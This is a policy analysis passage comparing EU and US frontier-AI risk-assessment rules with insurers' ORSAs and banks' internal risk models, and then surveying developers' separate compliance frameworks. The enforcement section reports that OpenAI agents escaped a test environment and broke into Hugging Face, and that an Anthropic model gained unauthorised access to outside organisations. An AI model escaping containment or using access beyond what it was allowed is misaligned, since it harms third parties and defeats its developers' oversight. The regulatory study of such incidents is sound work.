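SB 53 leaves a developer much freedom. A developer could arguably cover the topic of third parties by explaining that it seldom uses them. The law also lacks the European rule that a developer may go ahead only if it finds the risk acceptable. Instead, it requires the developer to comply with whatever it wrote. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation, including a materially false statement about catastrophic risk. Because developers are judged against their own wording, they have a reason to choose it cautiously.

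California's law defines which dangers count. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped the control of its developer or user. The list omits manipulation of public opinion. It also omits ordinary help to a human hacker, which the European definition of cyber offence covers. An assessment written only for California would therefore leave gaps under the European rules.

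When it releases a new model, any developer above the computing threshold must publish a transparency report with basic facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Large developers must also include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. They can put all of this in a system card, and the law doesn't set a length for the summaries. Developers may redact material, but they must describe what kind they removed and why, as far as they safely can.

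Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of any assessment of the risks from using their models internally. The summaries are due every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule. They cover risks that release-based reports can miss, because a company may use a powerful model for months before selling it, or never sell it. The European duty to assess risk also applies before release, but a model still under test may not yet have a Model Report.

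The version of New York's RAISE Act that the governor and legislators agreed on in December 2025 closely follows California's law. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California, and a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. The law applies from 1 January 2027. Illinois SB 315 is similar but adds outside audits.

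| | EU Code of Practice | California's SB 53 | What the developer decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Topics** | Four named risks, a search for others, and a long list of contents for the Model Report | Ten topics for the framework and three kinds of catastrophic event | Which further risks to take seriously, and how much to write about each |
| **Thresholds** | Measurable tiers for each of the four risks, with at least one not yet reached | An explanation of how the developer sets its thresholds | Where each threshold lies and what level of risk is acceptable |
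| **Methods** | State-of-the-art evaluations, with outside evaluators in most cases | None | Which tests to run and how to score them |
| **Wording** | A form for facts about the model, but none for the risk assessment | None | Nearly all of the text |
| **Timing** | Framework two weeks before release; Model Report by release, then normally every six months for the most capable models | Transparency report by release; framework review every year; summaries on internal use every three months by default | When to test during development and, in California, whether to propose a different schedule for the summaries |

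The New York and Illinois laws would fill the California column in much the same way, apart from the differences already mentioned.

### From a line in the Code to a forecast

The forecasting requirement shows how much work a developer has to do to turn a rule into a statement about its own models. For each risk with tiers, the developer must estimate in its framework when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its existing models has reached. Tiers are mandatory for the four named risks, so it has to make at least four forecasts. These must cover models the developer expects to have, even if it doesn't plan to put them on the market.

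Suppose a company has three tiers for cyber offence and its best model has reached the first. The company might write: "We put the chance of having a tier 2 model at 40% by June 2027 and 80% by June 2028. We assume that scores on our simulated networks will keep rising at last year's rate. We are least sure whether skill on those networks carries over to real ones." The AI Office could plan around this forecast and check it later.

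The same company might instead write that it expects to reach tier 2 "in one to five years, depending on the pace of research". The Code allows time ranges of any width, but it requires the company to give its reasons, assumptions and uncertainties. That line alone wouldn't meet the requirement, though a page of general remarks about the pace of research might be enough.

The choice of tiers matters as much as the forecast. A company that sets tier 2 very high can honestly forecast a distant date for reaching it. The company also has a reason to prefer a distant date, because the Code requires developers to act before going ahead if they can foresee that the risk will soon be unacceptable. If a company forecasts that it will reach tier 2 in six months, the AI Office may ask whether the safeguards for that tier are ready.

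Checking forecasts takes time, since even well-calibrated 80% forecasts should be wrong one time in five. If ten developers made four forecasts each, the AI Office could still build a useful record within a few years. The record would be weaker if the developers all relied on the same source, and the Code allows them to consider surveys and estimates they produce together.

The public may never see these forecasts. A company's estimate of when it will have a much stronger model is commercially sensitive, so the company can probably remove it from the published summary. California doesn't require companies to make such a forecast.

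### How the Taskforce narrows the rules

The companies that signed the Code meet in a Signatory Taskforce, which the AI Office chairs and which is supposed to make them apply the Code consistently. On 27 March 2026 it discussed the forecasts and the risk of harmful manipulation. Manipulation does not fit easily into the Code's tiers because a developer can hardly test before release whether a model would distort the beliefs of a large population, whereas it can test whether a model can break into a computer. For risks outside the four that the Code names, a developer can use another criterion if tiers don't suit. Manipulation is one of the four, so it needs measurable tiers, and whatever measure signatories come to accept as reasonable will strongly influence what they all write.

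The meeting of 17 July 2026 dealt with *marginal-risk clauses*, which some developers may want in their safety frameworks. *Dispatch from Brussels* (Maiziere, 2026) describes them as provisions under which a company might match a competitor that has released an unsafe model. CADE Project's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* describes them more broadly, as provisions under which a company might change its approach to safety because competitors are deploying more capable and possibly unsafe models.

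There is a serious argument for such a clause. If a dangerous model is already widely available, a careful company that holds back a similar one may prevent little harm while losing business to a careless competitor. But a second dangerous model can add risk, because it may have different weaknesses and reach different users. Each company can also treat the last release as its new baseline. If each release meant to match the previous one is 5% riskier, the risk will be 63% higher after ten rounds (1.05<sup>10</sup>).

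The Code has no rule on these clauses. Companies may proceed only if they find the risk acceptable, but they write the criteria themselves, so a company could define "acceptable" by comparison with what is already on the market. The AI Office removed much of this discretion at the July meeting, when it told signatories that they could rely on such a clause only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards. Maiziere specifies that these safeguards are evidentiary and procedural.

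The AI Office's position fits the rest of the Code. A developer that claims its model is "similarly safe or safer" must know the reference model well. If another company made that model, the developer needs access to everything a full assessment would require, including the parameters. It also can't use a reference model that it has reason to think is unacceptable. Under a marginal-risk clause, the developer would instead compare its model with a competitor's model that it knows mostly from outside and believes to be dangerous. It is still unclear what evidence would be enough to invoke such a clause.

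None of this changed the Code's text. The AI Office can propose formal updates, and signatories would then decide whether to sign the new version. But the Code's preamble provides for reading the safety chapter in line with the AI Office's guidance on the AI Act. Remarks at a meeting may or may not count as guidance, but these came from the body that enforces the Act. Maiziere, of the British technology trade association techUK, advised members who had signed or were considering it to read the qualification carefully. In practice, a signatory that writes a marginal-risk clause now has less freedom than it had in June.

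At the July meeting, the AI Office also explained how studying the way people use a model can count towards the required monitoring after release. It said these studies add to tests before release but can't replace them. About five weeks later, the AI Office sent developers its first formal questions, including some about monitoring.

### Should regulators fix more?

"Below tier 2" means different things in two companies' reports if one company's second cyber tier begins when a model can find an unknown software flaw and the other's begins when it can take over a corporate network. Shared definitions would let the AI Office compare the reports and would make the rules easier to enforce. An official can easily tell whether a framework arrived within five working days, but to fault a safety margin, the official has to show that it wasn't "appropriate", which the Code defines as suitable and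 necessary for the purpose. A company's lawyers could dispute that at length.

The case for less detail is that nobody yet knows which methods work best, as Samwald and colleagues acknowledge in their preamble, and that models change quickly. A test that separates dangerous models from safe ones this year may be one that all models pass next year, but the AI Office has promised only to review the Code at least every two years. After considering how closely to specify performance, the drafters said in the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) that the Code would contain no key performance indicators, which are set measures of whether a company has done what it promised.

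The Code is much more specific about computer security. It lists encryption of at least 256-bit strength, multi-factor authentication and a check at least every six months on who has access to a model's parameters. A developer may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective. The greater detail on security is reasonable because companies have been protecting computer systems for decades and agree on many of the basics, but they have much less experience of testing whether a model would escape human control.

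The Code sets its standard for evaluations mostly through the phrase "state of the art", which it defines as the forefront of research and technology, beyond best practice. Best practice is what developers of these advanced models accept as best. The standard can therefore rise without changes to the Code, but it also encourages developers to copy one another's tests, including any blind spots.

It seems sensible to fix what developers report before fixing how they test. A duty to report every threshold and every relevant result can still apply when the science changes, while a compulsory test that turns out to be poor would leave the same gap in every report. But cyber tests, where a model either breaks into a system or fails to, may be ready for common definitions well before manipulation tests are.

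### Enforcement up to December 2026

The Commission could not enforce the rules for general-purpose models until 2 August 2026, a year after they began to apply. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the AI Office can request technical documents, run its own evaluations, demand corrections and impose fines. The Act caps fines for developers of general-purpose models at 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A Commission official said the AI Office meant to keep up a "constructive dialogue" with developers. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, which had signed an open letter on enforcement, wanted the office to use its powers early because she expected the first three to six months to set the tone for years.

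The AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August and divides the requests into two groups. One concerned security, outside evaluation and monitoring. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. The AI Office can fine a company for a misleading answer.

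By then officials had more to ask about, because over the summer OpenAI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), a second-hand account, says Euronews reported in October that the AI Office had sent the two companies requests because it found the documents they had volunteered insufficient. If this is right, the companies' own documents left out what the regulator most wanted to know. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers such incidents at all, as Constantin (2026) notes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*.

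Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, told Portuguese journalists in November that all the companies had answered the August questions and that her staff were studying the replies, according to DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*. On 6 November the AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions specifically about the incidents. It asked how many there had been, which had happened in Europe, which models had caused them and what the companies had changed afterwards.

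The companies had been filing incident reports, for which the Code requires detailed contents, including the dates, the harm and an analysis of the cause. Virkkunen nevertheless told ECO, in *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some incidents from the press. She said this was partly because the companies themselves sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing. This is one official's description, but it points to a limit on any template, which is that developers can't report information they don't have.

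The AI Office usually starts by requesting information, and Virkkunen said investigations could follow. In late November the Commission was still gathering information. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, The Future Society and other groups urged EU leaders to go further if necessary, up to fines and removing models from the market. They also pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results.

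## Did insurers' and banks' own risk assessments stay their own?

European insurers have sent supervisors their own risk assessments since 2016, and large banks have used their own credit risk models in capital calculations for even longer. Both had reasons to make their risks look small. Their record is probably the closest guide to how AI developers will behave under similar duties. Researchers could check some of the banks' estimates because they could see whether borrowers repaid their loans.

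### How an ORSA works

An insurer holds capital, money beyond what it expects to pay out, so it can still pay claims after a terrible year. Solvency II, the EU's rulebook for insurers, sets a capital requirement that should be enough for all but the worst year in 200. Most insurers calculate this requirement with a standard formula. According to *Insurance Undertakings’ Own Risk and Solvency Assessments* (2019), a report by Sweden's financial supervisor, Finansinspektionen, regulators designed the formula for a fictitious average European insurer, so it doesn't fit any real one exactly.

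In its ORSA, the insurer works out for itself what it needs. Society of Actuaries in Ireland's *How to go about the Life ORSA* (2012) reprints the legal text, Article 45 of the Solvency II directive. The insurer goes through roughly these steps at least once a year, and again after any significant change in its risks:

1. Staff list the risks the firm faces or could face, including ones that the formula leaves out, such as damage to its reputation or trouble at its parent company.
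2. They estimate how much capital the firm needs for those risks over its business plan, usually three to five years. They may use their own methods.
3. They project whether the firm will keep meeting the official requirement over that period, both if things go as planned and if they go badly.
4. They compare the firm's risks with the assumptions behind the standard formula and report any significant differences.
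5. The board, which should have helped choose the methods and stress tests, challenges the results and takes them into account in its decisions.
6. The firm sends a report to its supervisor.

Suppose an insurer covers homes along one stretch of coast, and the standard formula sets its capital requirement at €100 million. Its staff know that one storm could hit most of its customers, so they add €30 million. They subtract €5 million because its investments are safer than average, and conclude that it needs €125 million. The supervisor could have calculated the €100 million itself, but it learns something from the €25 million difference and the reasons for it.

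Article 45 also states that the ORSA "shall not serve to calculate a capital requirement". The coastal insurer can therefore report €125 million without automatically having to hold it, which gives it less reason to report a lower figure. Some reason remains, because a supervisor can impose extra capital on a firm whose risks differ greatly from the formula's assumptions. Finansinspektionen tells insurers that reporting a difference will not necessarily lead to further action.

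### Thin guidance, and how it grew

The EU's insurance authority, EIOPA, thought about giving insurers a model report and decided against it. In EIOPA's *Consultation Paper on the Proposal for Guidelines on Forward Looking assessment* (2013), it explained that a template could compromise the insurer's own assessment. Detailed instructions about the report might influence how the firm designed the process behind it, and then the assessment itself. EIOPA acknowledged that reports without a common structure would be harder to compare. It preferred to specify what the assessment should achieve and leave the method to the firm, and the industry groups it consulted agreed. (EIOPA took a stricter line on comments about its own paper, which it would not process unless they arrived in its template.)

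The Irish actuaries also said the lack of prescription was deliberate, and quoted a speaker who thought too much guidance would turn risk management into compliance. Their own paper, about 50 pages long, has a skeleton outline of an ORSA report in an appendix, so insurers who wanted a template could get one from their own profession.

EIOPA's guidance lacked detail mainly on methods. Its draft contained 25 guidelines, which listed the documents an insurer should keep and the minimum contents of its ORSA policy and of its report to the supervisor. National supervisors then added their own expectations. Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) set out what it expects from an ORSA in *SS19/16* (2016). It observed that good reports often have a clear summary and "are not too long". It also wanted a separate policy document, for which it gave ten examples of good practice, and evidence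 that the board had discussed the results.

The British statement has barely grown. The PRA revised it at the end of 2024, as part of the wider replacement of EU-derived law described in its *PS15/24*, but the paragraphs on strategy, stress testing and the board are still dated 2016. Other requirements have added more to the ORSA. Kistnassamy, Ford and Stroud (2024) report in *Solvent Exit Planning for Insurers* that insurers may use the ORSA to include a newly required analysis of how they would wind themselves up. This saves firms a separate document but adds another section to the ORSA that the supervisor asked for.

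The Gibraltar Financial Services Commission's *GFSC Guidance Note Solvency 2* (2025) follows the statement almost word for word, including the sentence that tells insurers to make their ORSA policies detailed "rather than generic". One reason to copy it is a general effort to align Gibraltar's guidance with Britain's, which Chambers' *Gibraltar Financial Services Commission Changes of Control Updates* describes in a note on a different subject. The commission also added requirements that insurers break down their strategy by line of business, test scenarios "on the edge of plausibility", and attach their full list of risks if it isn't already in the report. A companion note explains how the commission applies EIOPA's ORSA guidelines, which date from February 2015, so insurers in Gibraltar have both sets to read.

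The Central Bank of Trinidad and Tobago's *Own Risk and Solvency Assessment (ORSA) Guideline* (2026) prohibits insurers from treating the ORSA as a compliance exercise. The bank expects their methods and reports to vary. The guideline's appendices also list 14 risks to consider and set out a format for the report.

Most of these demands are reasonable on their own. An insurer should think about cyber risk, and a board should read the assessment it signs. But together the demands leave staff less time for risks that aren't on the list.

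### What supervisors found when they read the reports

Sweden's financial supervisor, Finansinspektionen, surveyed 31 insurers of different sizes, visited three of them, and read insurers' reports. All 31 said they had based their view of the capital they needed on their own risks. But Finansinspektionen found in the reports that most insurers had based it on the standard formula. Seven of the 31 gave exactly the same figure as the formula. Many others set their needs at a fixed percentage of the official requirement, such as 120%, and rarely showed how they had arrived at that percentage.

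The comparison with the formula's assumptions was also often weak. Insurers tended to explain why the formula suited them, although the law required them to explain how they differed from its assumptions. Only nine of the 31 had defined what would count as a significant difference, and only two of those had used a number.

The Swedish insurers had no compulsory report template, but they copied from another official text, the standard formula, which gave them a ready answer. A regulator that refuses to publish a template may still get uniform reports if it publishes a calculation that firms can use in place of their own judgement.

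Some of the findings were positive. Twenty insurers had considered risks that the formula omits, such as running short of cash, and 18 used at least some methods or assumptions of their own. Most said the ORSA had affected their capital management, business planning and products, including decisions about dividends, growth targets and how much reinsurance to buy (which passes some of their risk to another company). But these were the insurers' own accounts, and the supervisor often couldn't tell from the reports or the board minutes how anyone had used the ORSA. Eleven insurers had outsourced some or all of the work. If the same few consultants serve several insurers, one mistake can appear in all of those insurers' reports.

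The Isle of Man Financial Services Authority's *Own Risk and Solvency Assessment Thematic Report and Feedback* (2024) draws on questionnaires from 93 non-life insurers that the authority classed as low impact, and on a closer look at ten of them. The island's rules require some of these insurers to check whether their risks differ materially from the assumptions behind their capital requirement. Every insurer that made the check reported no material difference.

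Any one of these answers might be true, since these may be simple businesses that the formula fits well, but it is harder to believe that all of them are. If 20 insurers each had an independent 20% chance of differing materially, the chance that none did would be about 1% (0.8<sup>20</sup>). When every firm gives the same answer, the supervisor also can't use it to tell firms apart.

The questionnaires contained other signs that firms were relying on the regulator's rules. Some insurers explained how far ahead they looked only by citing the regulator's code. A significant number aimed to hold 150% of the official capital requirement, and 48% had not considered what extra capital their own risks might require. The Isle of Man Financial Services Authority told insurers not to use the official requirement as a substitute for assessing their own circumstances. Finansinspektionen had made much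 the same complaint five years earlier.

These reviews don't show whether ORSAs have made insurers safer, because neither supervisor compared firms that did a thorough ORSA with firms that didn't. A firm may also learn something from the exercise even if its report is dull. The reviews do show that insurers asked for their own assessment don't always produce one.

### The use test and the reverse stress test

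Supervisors have two tools for checking whether a polished report reflects how a firm manages its risks. One is the use test, which requires the firm to use its risk assessment in its own decisions. The formal version applies to firms that want to replace a standard calculation with their own internal model. Under Basel II, the international rules for banks, a bank that built a system for rating borrowers had to use the ratings to approve loans and manage its risks, not only to satisfy its supervisor. The ORSA has a looser version in Article 45, which requires insurers to take the assessment into account in their strategic decisions.

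A supervisor can check when an assessment was done. If a Swedish insurer plans a step that would change its risks, Finansinspektionen expects it to redo the relevant part of the ORSA before deciding, so that the board can use the result.

The PRA suggests that insurers keep a log of key decisions and a list of follow-up actions with names attached. These records help an honest supervisor and an honest firm, but they are also the kind that Michael Power expected organisations to create for auditors. Decisions that require a firm to give something up are better evidence than paperwork, which is easier to produce. For example, an insurer that cut its dividend because of its ORSA probably believed its findings.

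The other tool is the reverse stress test, in which a firm assumes it has failed and works out what could have caused the failure. In an ordinary stress test, the firm estimates the effects of a given bad event. The PRA expects insurers to define what failure would mean for them and then describe the events that could cause it.

Suppose the coastal insurer holds €125 million. It tests a storm that would cost €80 million and reports that it would survive. Because the insurer chose the storm, a reader learns little from the result. In a reverse test, the insurer has to work out how it could lose all €125 million. Its staff might find that two ordinary storms in one season would be enough, because its reinsurance covers only the first. Neither storm would have looked alarming if listed as a separate scenario.

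A reverse stress test is hard to fill with boilerplate because the firm must describe what would make it fail and can't just say it would be fine. A firm can still evade the test by choosing an absurd cause, such as an asteroid, or by leaving the test out. On the Isle of Man, 29% of insurers did not include one in their reports, although the rules there list it among the methods an ORSA must include.

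### Building a rule out of self-assessments

In July 2026 the International Association of Insurance Supervisors (IAIS), which sets global standards, proposed a more ambitious use for ORSAs. Its *Thematic note on how to build a risk-based solvency (RBS) regime* (2026) is mainly for supervisors in poorer countries that don't yet have a risk-sensitive capital formula. It advises them to collect ORSAs first and build the formula from what insurers report. The supervisor would check that the formula covers the risks insurers take seriously, use their stress tests to help decide how much capital each risk should require, and use the capital they already aim to hold to help set the overall level.

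The note uses a made-up insurer to show what a supervisor might learn. This small property insurer holds 180% of the required capital, above its target of 150%, but would have only 90% after a severe shock to claims. A supervisor who saw only the 180% figure would leave the firm alone.

Peru tried out the ORSA in 2024. Its insurers calculated a baseline with the country's existing risk-based model. They could use their own models in a "free" scenario, and at this stage mostly did so for one kind of investment risk. They all tested the same four changes in interest rates, ranging from a fall of two percentage points to a rise of two. The IAIS reports that standard templates made the results much easier to analyse.

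If insurers write their ORSAs with an official model and the supervisor then uses those ORSAs to design official requirements, the supervisor will partly be getting its own assumptions back. The free scenario should help, but only if insurers do more with it than they did in the first trial.

The IAIS neither requires nor forbids a template. A supervisor may let every insurer design its own report, give small insurers a template at the start and withdraw it as their reports improve, or introduce one several years later to make the data easier to use. The note acknowledges that reports designed by insurers are long, inconsistent and difficult to compare, and that insurers may at first treat the ORSA as a compliance exercise. It finds that reports improve over time, particularly when supervisors discuss them with boards and send written comments. It also suggests requiring insurers to submit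 each report with tracked changes from the year before, so that a supervisor can quickly spot a firm whose business has doubled but whose report has barely changed.

Using ORSAs to set capital requirements also gives insurers more to lose by being frank. The IAIS warns that insurers will share their forecasts openly only if they trust the supervisor not to punish them. One insurer has little influence over a formula built from everyone's reports, but all insurers would gain if the formula produced low requirements. Banks had a far more direct incentive to understate risk, because under Basel II a bank's own estimates helped set its capital requirement.

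### When a bank's own estimate sets its capital

Basel II let a bank, with its supervisor's approval, estimate the chance that each borrower would default. An official formula converted that estimate into the capital the bank had to hold against the loan. For a company loan, with typical assumptions about its length and the losses after a default, the requirement was about €9.20 per €100 lent at a 2% chance of default and about €7.40 at 1%. A bank that lowered its estimate from 2% to 1% could therefore hold about a fifth less capital against the same loan.

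Germany introduced the system in 2007. Banks moved their loans onto their own models in stages, so for a time the same bank had some loans under its own model and others under the old approach, in which its estimates did not affect its capital. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2016), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, used detailed records of German bank loans to compare the two groups of loans.

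Banks assigned lower chances of default to loans whose capital requirements depended on the banks' own models than to other loans, but those loans defaulted more often. The estimates banks used for regulatory purposes were too low by about 0.5 to 1 percentage points, a large error when the typical estimate is only a few per cent. The recession after 2008 doesn't easily explain this, because it hit both groups of loans.

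Banks also charged higher interest on the loans under their own models. The people who set the prices seem to have known these loans were risky, while the figures sent to the regulator indicated low risk. This is a failed use test, and the evidence comes from interest rates, which the banks had no reason to adjust for the regulator's benefit.

Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, studied American loans that several banks make jointly to one company. The banks' estimates of that company's chance of default ought to be similar. Banks with less capital gave systematically lower estimates than the other lenders, and the pattern also held within a single bank as its capital rose and fell, so an honest difference in method is unlikely to explain it. Across a portfolio, the gap could reach one percentage point, enough to improve the capital ratio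 on a typical portfolio by as much as a third. The low-capital banks' estimates were also worse at explaining the loans' interest rates, so they were less informative as well as too optimistic.

In its 2013 study *Analysis of Risk-Weighted Assets for Credit Risk in the Banking Book*, the Basel Committee, which writes the international banking rules, asked 32 large banks to rate the same borrowers. The banks mostly agreed about which borrowers were riskier, but disagreed about how risky each one was. The differences could move a bank's reported capital ratio from 10% to as low as 8% or as high as 12%.

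In 2017 the committee responded with an *output floor*. A bank may still use its own models, but its risk-weighted assets, which determine how much capital it needs, can't fall below 72.5% of the standard method's figure. If the standard method gives €100 billion and the bank's models give €55 billion, the bank must use €72.5 billion. The committee also stopped banks from using their own models for some kinds of risk. Countries are phasing in the floor over several years, and the EU started in January 2025.

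The floor limits how much a bank can gain from optimistic estimates, but it also reduces the reward for accurate ones. The bank in the example would hold the same capital whether its models gave €55 billion or €70 billion, so it has less reason to find out which is right. And a bank whose loans are very safe must hold capital as though they were riskier. The committee accepted these drawbacks because it no longer trusted the models enough to do without a limit.

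### When the supervisor runs the model

The US Federal Reserve (the Fed) avoided self-serving estimates from banks by making its own. In its annual stress test, the Fed uses its own models to estimate how much each large bank would lose in a severe recession, with high unemployment and falling house prices. The banks supply data on their loans and investments. Since 2020 the results have helped to set each bank's capital requirement, which a bank can't lower by being optimistic about its borrowers.

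But banks can learn what leads the Fed's models to project large losses. *Are the Federal Reserve's Stress Test Results Predictable?* (Glasserman and Tangirala, 2015) compared the published results of the first few rounds of stress tests. For banks that took part in both 2013 and 2014, the projected losses in the two years were almost perfectly correlated. Glasserman and Tangirala concluded that the tests were becoming more predictable, and so arguably less informative, and suggested more varied scenarios.

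Predictable results aren't necessarily a fault. A bank's loans don't change much in a year, so a similar recession scenario should produce similar losses. But a bank could use the predictability to move its money into assets for which the Fed's models predict small losses, even if those assets are riskier than the models suggest. If many banks did the same, they would all lose money together when the models turned out to be wrong.

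Banks may also copy the Fed's models, because a better model of their own gains them little if the Fed's number sets their capital. Ben Bernanke, then the Fed's chair, gave this as a reason for keeping the Fed's models secret in 2013, when he warned of a "model monoculture" vulnerable to a single mistake. The Fed repeated the warning in 2017. The banks' models are confidential too, so outsiders can't easily find out how much copying has happened, and the claim that the models converge is based more on banks' incentives than on measurement.

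Secrecy has drawbacks too. In *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests*, Leitner and Williams (2023) built a theoretical model in which a regulator decides whether to reveal its test. Banks game the test if they know it, but if it stays secret, cautious banks avoid some useful investments for fear of failing. The regulator can reduce that fear by making the test easier, but in some cases it does better to reveal part of the test. Secrecy also raises a question of fairness, because a bank may have to hold billions more in capital without knowing why.

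The Fed has become more open about its models. In 2019 it agreed to publish more about them, including the loss rates they produce for different groups of loans. Banking associations sued in December 2024, arguing that the Fed should have let the public comment on the models and scenarios. In October 2025 the Fed proposed to publish the models and scenarios for comment, and to seek comment on major changes to the models before using them. Michael Barr, a governor who had earlier led the Fed's bank supervision, voted against the proposal. Publishing the models should expose their errors, but it will also make the models easier to copy.

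### What carries over to AI

The financial record suggests that assessments go wrong in different ways depending on their consequences. Swedish insurers, whose ORSAs did not set their capital, often copied the official answer. German banks took their models seriously enough to get them approved, and their estimates reduced the capital they had to hold. An AI developer under the EU's Code of Practice is in a position closer to that of the banks, because its own conclusion determines whether it may release a model. California's law has no such rule, so copying and vagueness may be the greater danger there.

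Regulators could compare how several AI developers assess the same risk, as with the 32 banks. For example, they could give five developers the same openly available model and ask each which tier of its own framework the model belongs in, and why. Regulators could then see whether one developer was consistently more lenient than the others without waiting for a disaster. As with the banks, the comparison would reveal disagreement but not who was right, and even if all five agreed, they might all have overlooked the same problem.

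Regulators could also apply the use test to AI developers, and compare a developer's risk report with what the company tells others. German banks' loan prices showed how risky they really thought their borrowers were. Similarly, a developer might write in its risk report that a model gives little help with cyberattacks while its sales staff describe the same model to security firms as an expert hacker. A regulator who has both descriptions can ask the company to explain the difference.

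Reverse stress tests don't need a history of losses, so they are well suited to AI. A developer could suppose that someone stole its best model and that the developer noticed a month later, then work out what must have failed. The EU Code already comes close to this by requiring developers to state the conditions under which their safety argument would no longer hold.

An output floor is harder to copy for AI, because it relies on banks and insurers measuring protection in money. Capital covers a loss whatever caused it, so an insurer that prepared for storms can use the same money after an earthquake. AI safeguards protect against specific risks, so a filter that blocks questions about viruses doesn't stop a thief from copying the model. These safeguards don't add up to a total, so a regulator can't require 72.5% of one. It can set minimum safeguards that apply whatever the developer's own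 assessment finds, and the Code's list of security measures partly does this.

The argument for keeping a supervisor's test secret is stronger in AI than in banking. A bank that knows the test still has to buy different assets to improve its result. A developer can train a model on the questions and change its score without making the model any safer. The AI Office could publish the kinds of task it uses and how it scores them, but keep the actual tasks secret and replace them regularly. Developers would then know what to prepare for and could contest a bad method.

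The most important difference is in the data. Behn, Haselmann and Vig had records of thousands of borrowers who had defaulted or repaid, so they could show that banks' estimates were too low. Nobody can do this for the chance that an AI model helps to cause an epidemic. The difference is smaller for rare financial disasters. If an insurer claims that it would fail only once in 200 years when the true figure is once in 100, it still has a 74% chance of getting through 30 years without failing (0.99<sup>30</sup>), so its record would probably not reveal the error. But insurers can at least extrapolate from smaller storms to larger ones, and AI developers don't yet know whether small incidents help to predict big ones. Basel II also required banks to have at least five years of data before they could estimate a borrower's chance of default, whereas developers often replace their most advanced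 models in less than a year.

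## Why do some developers now keep one policy for themselves and another for the regulator?

Anthropic and OpenAI each keep two accounts of how they manage severe risks from their models, one for themselves and one for the regulator. German banks also kept two accounts, giving their regulator one assessment of a borrower and setting the loan's interest rate according to another. Unlike the banks, the developers do this openly, and the regulator's version isn't simply a weaker copy of their own.

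Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025, thirteen days before SB 53 took effect. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) called Anthropic the first major AI company to detail such plans. Anthropic said the new document would be its compliance framework for SB 53 and other rules, while its Responsible Scaling Policy, which dates from 2023, would remain a voluntary statement of what it thinks best practice should be, even where that differs from the law. It describes much of the compliance framework as an evolution of what it had done for years, and when it backed the EU's Code, it said the mandatory frameworks would build on its own policy.

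In February 2026, Anthropic wrote in its voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that it wants to keep the policy focused on the catastrophic risks it considers most important, and that it will use separate documents for legal requirements that go further or merely differ. In a footnote, it declines to adopt any law's definition of "catastrophic risk".

OpenAI (2026) followed on 28 May with its *Frontier Governance Framework*. The company said its Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach, and that the new document applies the relevant parts to specific legal duties. OpenAI designates the new document as the framework that SB 53 requires, but for the EU it is only the public summary of a longer Safety and Security Framework. OpenAI therefore has at least three documents on the subject, and outsiders can't read the one it wrote for the AI Office.

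### What the other developers did

The other large developers don't appear to have split their policies. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from AI, grades nine companies in its *AI Safety Index* (2026) and lists the documents it could find by 3 June 2026. The index doesn't cover Microsoft, one of twelve companies with a published policy according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

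| Developer | Published safety policy | Separate compliance framework | EU Code's safety chapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Frontier Compliance Framework (December 2025) | Signed |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework, version 2 (April 2025) | Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) | Signed |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework, version 3.1 (April 2026) | None known | Signed, as Google |
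| Meta | Advanced AI Scaling Framework, version 2 (April 2026) | None known | Not signed |
| Microsoft | One policy, by METR's count | None known | Signed |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework (August 2025) | None known | Signed |
| Mistral | None known | None known | Signed |

Mistral may have a framework that its row doesn't show, because signatories send theirs to the AI Office and don't always have to publish a summary. The Institute also lists an older Meta document, the Frontier AI Framework of July 2025. Meta's newer document is labeled "version 2", so it looks like a successor rather than a second policy for regulators.

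Google DeepMind has tried to make one policy serve every purpose. Its page about *The Frontier Safety Framework* lists four versions since May 2024, and Kira Nolan, a writer for an AI news site, found no separate compliance document from Google DeepMind when she compared the big laboratories in *OpenAI Mapped Its Safety Stack to the Law*. Instead, the single policy now uses regulatory language. The stated aim of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is to address severe risks from models' "high-impact capabilities", a term the EU's AI Act also uses. Google also says it considers its models' capabilities, propensities and affordances (roughly, what a model can do, what it tends to do, and what tools and access it has). The Code sorts sources of risk under the same three terms.

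These are useful distinctions, and Google may have wanted them anyway. But readers of a merged policy can't tell which parts come from the company's own thinking and which from the regulator's list. With two documents, they can at least compare them.

### How the pairs differ

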